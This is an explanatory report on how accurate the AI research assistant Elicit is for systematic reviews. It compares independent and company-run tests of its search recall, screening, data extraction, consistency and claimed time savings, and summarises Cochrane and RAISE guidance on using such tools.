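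Elicit says that general chatbots are unsuitable for systematic reviews because they don't follow a standard process with reproducible searches and documented exclusions. It has to defend its Research Agent on different grounds, and points to its "harness", the software that surrounds the language model, guides its reasoning and checks the process. On BioDecisionBench, the company's own test of advice on drug development, the agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5. This is weak evidence of a general advantage, since Elicit designed both the agent and the test around its own idea of rigorous reasoning.

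Specialised rivals offer many of the same features. Undermind asks follow-up questions, reads hundreds of papers, follows citation trails, writes reports with citations and alerts users to new work. It also connects to Claude and ChatGPT. Asta, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), overlaps with Elicit on search. Ai2 lets other software use its paper-search tools through MCP, and it runs Semantic Scholar, the database that Elicit started with.

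Elicit differs more clearly from Undermind in what it does after the search. Times Higher Education's *Beyond search* recommends Elicit for extracting and combining data from many papers, and describes Undermind as a search agent that imitates how people look for literature. Either tool might be enough for a quick overview of creatine research. The case for Elicit is stronger when a reviewer needs to show why each study was included or excluded and where each number came from.

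## How accurate Elicit is and what researchers can trust it with

Independent tests have found Elicit better at extracting data from papers than at finding the papers. These tests used versions from April 2023 to June 2025. The company's own tests of later versions give higher figures, probably because the product has improved but also because some of the tests were easier.

### Finding the studies

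In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder entered the questions from four finished reviews into Elicit. They adjusted its screening criteria to match each review's and counted how many of the relevant papers it kept. Mean recall was 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Lau and Golder say a systematic review's search should have a recall of at least 90%.

In this table, precision describes the papers each search returned before screening:

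| Review | Elicit's recall | Original recall | Elicit's precision | Original precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 27.6% | 96.6% | 5.4% | 14.7% |
| Physical activity programmes | 25.5% | 98.0% | 4.8% | 1.03% |
| Fertility treatment | 69.2% | 92.3% | 8.0% | 13.8% |
| Breast reconstruction | 35.6% | 91.1% | 4.8% | 0.65% |

Elicit's search didn't return most of the 125 missed papers, probably because it ranked them too low. Even with perfect screening, Elicit would have found only 104 (53%) of the 195 papers that the original reviewers included.

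Screening also did badly, keeping only 70 of those 104, and it was inconsistent. Elicit excluded a paper that scored exactly 4.8, the cut-off, but included others with the same score, which rounding might explain. Rounding doesn't explain the inconsistency in another review, where the same paper appeared twice in the results and Elicit excluded one copy with a score of 4.1 but included the other with 4.8.

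Elicit did best on the fertility review, which covered one class of drugs. Lau and Golder suspect that drug reviews have clearer criteria than public health reviews, where recall was lowest.

The paper also reports a mean precision of 41.8% for Elicit and 7.55% for the original searches, but these figures are not comparable because Elicit's was measured after screening and the original searches' before. In the vaping review, 16 of the 38 papers left after Elicit's screening were relevant (42%), as were 56 of the 381 records the reviewers found before screening (15%). The 56 papers left after the reviewers' screening were all relevant by definition, because the reviewers' decisions were the standard for relevance.

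A fairer comparison uses the 500 papers that Elicit retrieved before screening. In the vaping review, at least 27 of them (5.4%) were relevant. The mean across the four reviews was 5.75%, slightly below that of the original searches. Elicit was more precise in the two reviews where the database searches had returned thousands of records, and less precise in the other two.

Elicit's shortlist is still useful when a researcher needs some relevant papers quickly, for example to estimate the cost of a review for a grant proposal. Elicit also found 11 relevant papers that the original reviewers had missed, including four fertility trials that neither MEDLINE nor Embase, the main medical databases, had indexed. These extra papers are a good reason to run Elicit after a normal search, though not instead of one.

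Lau and Golder chose recent reviews that GPT-3 could not have seen in training. A newer model might have seen some of them, but that would have helped Elicit, so it can't explain the low recall. Elicit seems to have improved over time. Lau and Golder cite an April 2023 test by Bernard and colleagues in which Elicit found 3 of 17 studies, or 18%. The 2025 figures, counted the same way, range from 24% to 67%, although the topics were different.

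### The company's search tests

Elicit tests its search on BioASQ, a collection of questions written by biomedical experts, who also choose papers sufficient to answer each one. In July 2026, Elicit reported that its first 50 results contained an average of 60.3% of those papers across 5,486 questions. The next best academic search engine, OpenAlex's keyword search, found 47.4%.

The following month, *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026) reported a bigger lead over general web search services. The best of these, Exa, found 40.3%, but it was the only one of the four rivals that returned enough results for a comparison at 50 results each. With ten results each, Elicit found 39.1% and Perplexity 35.7%.

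The 60.3% recall on BioASQ doesn't mean that recall has risen since Lau and Golder measured 39.5%, because the two tests measure different things. A systematic reviewer wants every eligible study, whereas BioASQ only measures whether a search finds the papers an expert happened to pick. Half of the BioASQ questions have six papers or fewer on their lists, and the question of whether astronauts have a higher risk of cancer has two. Finding or missing a relevant paper that isn't on the list doesn't affect the score, even if that paper answers the question just as well as the listed ones. BioASQ is therefore better for ranking search engines than for estimating how much of the literature a search misses.

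*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract by four Pfizer employees and four Elicit employees, describes a more relevant test. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues searched for the studies included in 888 Cochrane reviews and reported a mean recall of 95.0%. By comparison, the 500 papers Elicit retrieved in Lau and Golder's test included 75% of the papers in one Cochrane review and 49% of those in the other.

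Some of this gain is probably real, since Elicit now also draws on PubMed and OpenAlex. But the test was also easier. Tang and colleagues used each review's published title as the query, and they counted only studies with a digital object identifier (DOI), which probably excluded some obscure ones. The reviews they used averaged about 8.5 such studies, while the two that Lau and Golder used had 48 and 41 papers. The abstract also doesn't give the number of results per search, which can greatly affect recall. On BioASQ, Elicit's recall rose from 39% with 10 results to 71% with 200. Until an independent team repeats the test on the current version, the 95% figure is a reason to try Elicit's search again but not to rely on it alone.

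A known weakness of searching by meaning is that the same search can return different papers when repeated, but none of these tests measured this. Lau and Golder could not see the full query that Elicit ran, so nobody could repeat their search exactly. Elicit describes its newer keyword search as fully reproducible.

### Screening

In the company's first test, in March 2025, Elicit kept 93.6% of relevant papers and rejected 62.8% of irrelevant ones. In the 2026 test by Tang and colleagues, the figures for abstracts were 96.9% and 92.5%. The two tests used different papers, so the increases aren't purely due to better software.

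If the 2026 figures hold, Elicit would save a lot of reading. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant. Elicit would keep about 97 of the relevant records and 743 of the others, leaving the team about 840 to read. Only 12% of those would be relevant, compared with the 70% that Tang and colleagues report, because relevant papers made up 15% of their test set but make up only 1% of the records in this example.

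For this reason, a reviewer should focus more on the share of relevant papers that Elicit keeps. The only independent figure for that share, 67% from Lau and Golder's four reviews, predates the current screening models.

### Extracting the data

*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared data extracted by Elicit and ChatGPT with data that pairs of people had extracted for three health reviews. In July 2024 each tool extracted three items from each of 30 articles: participant characteristics, the study design, and an item specific to the review's main outcome. An answer counted as correct if it missed at most one data point.

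Elicit got 83 of 90 extractions right (92%), and ChatGPT got 80 (89%). The difference was not statistically significant. With so few extractions, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 percentage points in ChatGPT's favour to 12 in Elicit's.

The paper reports 92% for both Elicit's precision and its recall. But Elicit always returned something, so the researchers recorded no misses. By the usual formula, its recall would be 83 ÷ 83, or 100%. They divided by all 90 extractions instead, so the 92% is best read as accuracy.

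It also doesn't show where the errors were. Elicit got every study design and every set of participant characteristics right, but only 23 of the 30 review-specific items, or 77%. All four of its confabulations were among those 30 items, a rate of 13%, compared with 4% overall. Three included numbers that appeared nowhere in the article. A review's conclusions often depend on these review-specific items. Every question in the test had an answer in the article, so the test can't show how often Elicit would invent an answer when there is none.

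*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) reports results that look much worse. The study compared Elicit's answers on seven items from each of 20 randomised trials with summaries that trained researchers had written for a German-language nursing platform. Elicit gave equal information in 20.7% of cases and more in 29.3%. It left out something important in 45.7% and gave different or wrong information in 4.3%.

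The two studies mostly disagree about omissions. Helms Andersen and colleagues allowed one missing data point, while Bianchi and colleagues counted any important omission as a partial match. Helms Andersen and colleagues also refined their prompts over four rounds and used Elicit's high-accuracy mode, whereas Bianchi and colleagues mostly used Elicit's standard columns and changed only two. People writing a summary for nurses may also have chosen different details than a review team would want.

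Elicit made outright errors at similar rates in the two studies, in 4 of 90 extractions in one and 6 of 140 in the other. In both, it did worse on results than on study design. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, Elicit described the intervention's effects incompletely for 19 of the 20 trials.

The company's figures are higher but are little help in judging how accurately Elicit extracts studies' results. Tang and colleagues report an extraction accuracy of 95.6% over 319 tasks, all of which concerned methods, participants or interventions. Elicit also reports that VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm, checked 1,511 extractions for a review of educational interventions and found nine errors. In the company's 2025 internal test, a language model judged 94% of the answers correct. But Elicit had found that such judgments agreed with people's only 89% of the time, so they can measure a 6% error rate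 only roughly.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items in systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor. So Elicit could be as accurate as one hurried reviewer and still be less accurate than two careful ones who compare their work.

### Whether the answers stay the same

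*Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews* (Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) tested Elicit's data extraction on seven reviews in the environmental and life sciences. Elicit gave the researchers free accounts but had no part in designing the study. Lagisz tried each prompt on eight papers and rewrote it up to four times if fewer than seven of the eight answers were right. Of 90 prompts, 70 reached this standard, 30 of them on the first attempt.

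The successful prompts tended to do worse on eight new papers. This isn't surprising, because some will have passed by luck. A prompt that gets seven out of eight answers right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%.

Lagisz's co-authors then ran the same prompts on the same papers from their own accounts. The extracted values agreed 90% of the time, but the supporting quotes agreed only 46% of the time and the explanations 30%. A colleague who repeats an extraction may therefore get different evidence to check, though quotes that differ aren't necessarily wrong, because two different quotes can support the same value.

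In May 2025 Elicit made its high-accuracy mode the default for all columns. When Lagisz repeated the extractions in June, only 77% of the values matched the first run. Some of the changes may have been corrections, but a team that has tuned its prompts on one version needs to retest them after an update.

### How reviewers use it

Nacht, Skaathun and colleagues (2026) used Elicit only to extract data for *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*. They searched four databases themselves, and at least two people screened each of 1,786 titles and abstracts. They then prompted Elicit to extract data, including barriers to the services, from the 25 remaining studies. One of three reviewers checked everything it extracted.

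Helms Andersen and colleagues instead recommend that one person extract the data first, Elicit extract it separately, and a second person resolve the differences. This takes more work than checking Elicit's answers, but it protects better against invented numbers. A checker may accept a plausible number too readily, whereas someone who has already read the paper and written down a different number will notice the conflict. Lagisz and colleagues also see Elicit as a second extractor. It uncovered eight errors in their human-made reference data, less than 1% of the total.

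VDI/VDE used Elicit to expand its review from 50 papers to 550. Researchers may have no realistic way to extract data from that many papers without such a tool, so a small error rate is easier to accept than in a review of 25 studies that three people can check.

### How much time it saves

Elicit claims that researchers can find papers, screen them and extract data in 80% less time "without compromising accuracy". The evaluation it published with this claim measured accuracy but did not time any reviews. Lau and Golder also quote a company figure of 16 hours saved per review. If both figures describe the same task, that task takes 20 hours by hand, far less than a full systematic review takes.

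Even if the 80% figure is right, it applies to only some of the work. If searching, screening and extraction take 60% of a team's hours, cutting them by 80% saves 48% of the total. A team that uses Elicit only for extraction, as Nacht and colleagues did, would save less and also has to spend time checking.

Checking an AI tool's work can take as much time as the tool saves. Elicit now offers to translate a search from one database's format to another's. Wills (2026), who designs such searches for a living, considers using generative AI for this task in *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools*, and expects that checking the translation would take about as long as doing it by hand.

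Little is known about how AI tools affect entire reviews, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning to improve evidence*, a study of reviews commissioned at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. In a 2022 survey that Tahmasebi and colleagues cite, 89% of respondents had used an automation tool and most reported saving time. But they often gave the tools up, mainly because they didn't know how well the tools performed.

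### What Cochrane and its allies advise

Cochrane allows its authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. It refers them to RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations that several organisations in the field have endorsed. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* summarises a joint position statement that holds reviewers responsible for all of their work, including the decision to use AI.

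RAISE guidance released in March 2026 lists Elicit, Undermind and Asta as examples of AI agents that write and run their own searches. It considers these agents acceptable for exploring the literature early on but not for "any formal evidence retrieval". This fits Lau and Golder's results. The guidance doesn't obviously rule out Elicit's keyword search, where the reviewer chooses and reports the query, and it asks for each function of a tool to be assessed separately.

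Cochrane is also running a study called CESAR to test AI tools inside real reviews. It compares several tools at once with a shared control group, and the researchers can add or drop tools without starting again, which suits software that changes every few months. Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 proposals. It rejected tools that had no public validation studies, as well as agents that carry out several tasks without human oversight. Cochrane's announcement doesn't name the other applicants, so the selection isn't evidence against Elicit.

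For some uses, RAISE asks a team to test the tool within its own review and to rely on it only if it performs well enough, for example as well as people do. A team using Elicit could extract some of the data by hand and compare it with Elicit's output. The sample needs to be fairly large. If a team checks 30 randomly chosen cells and finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 10%. To be reasonably sure the rate is below 1%, the team would have to check about 300 cells without finding an error.
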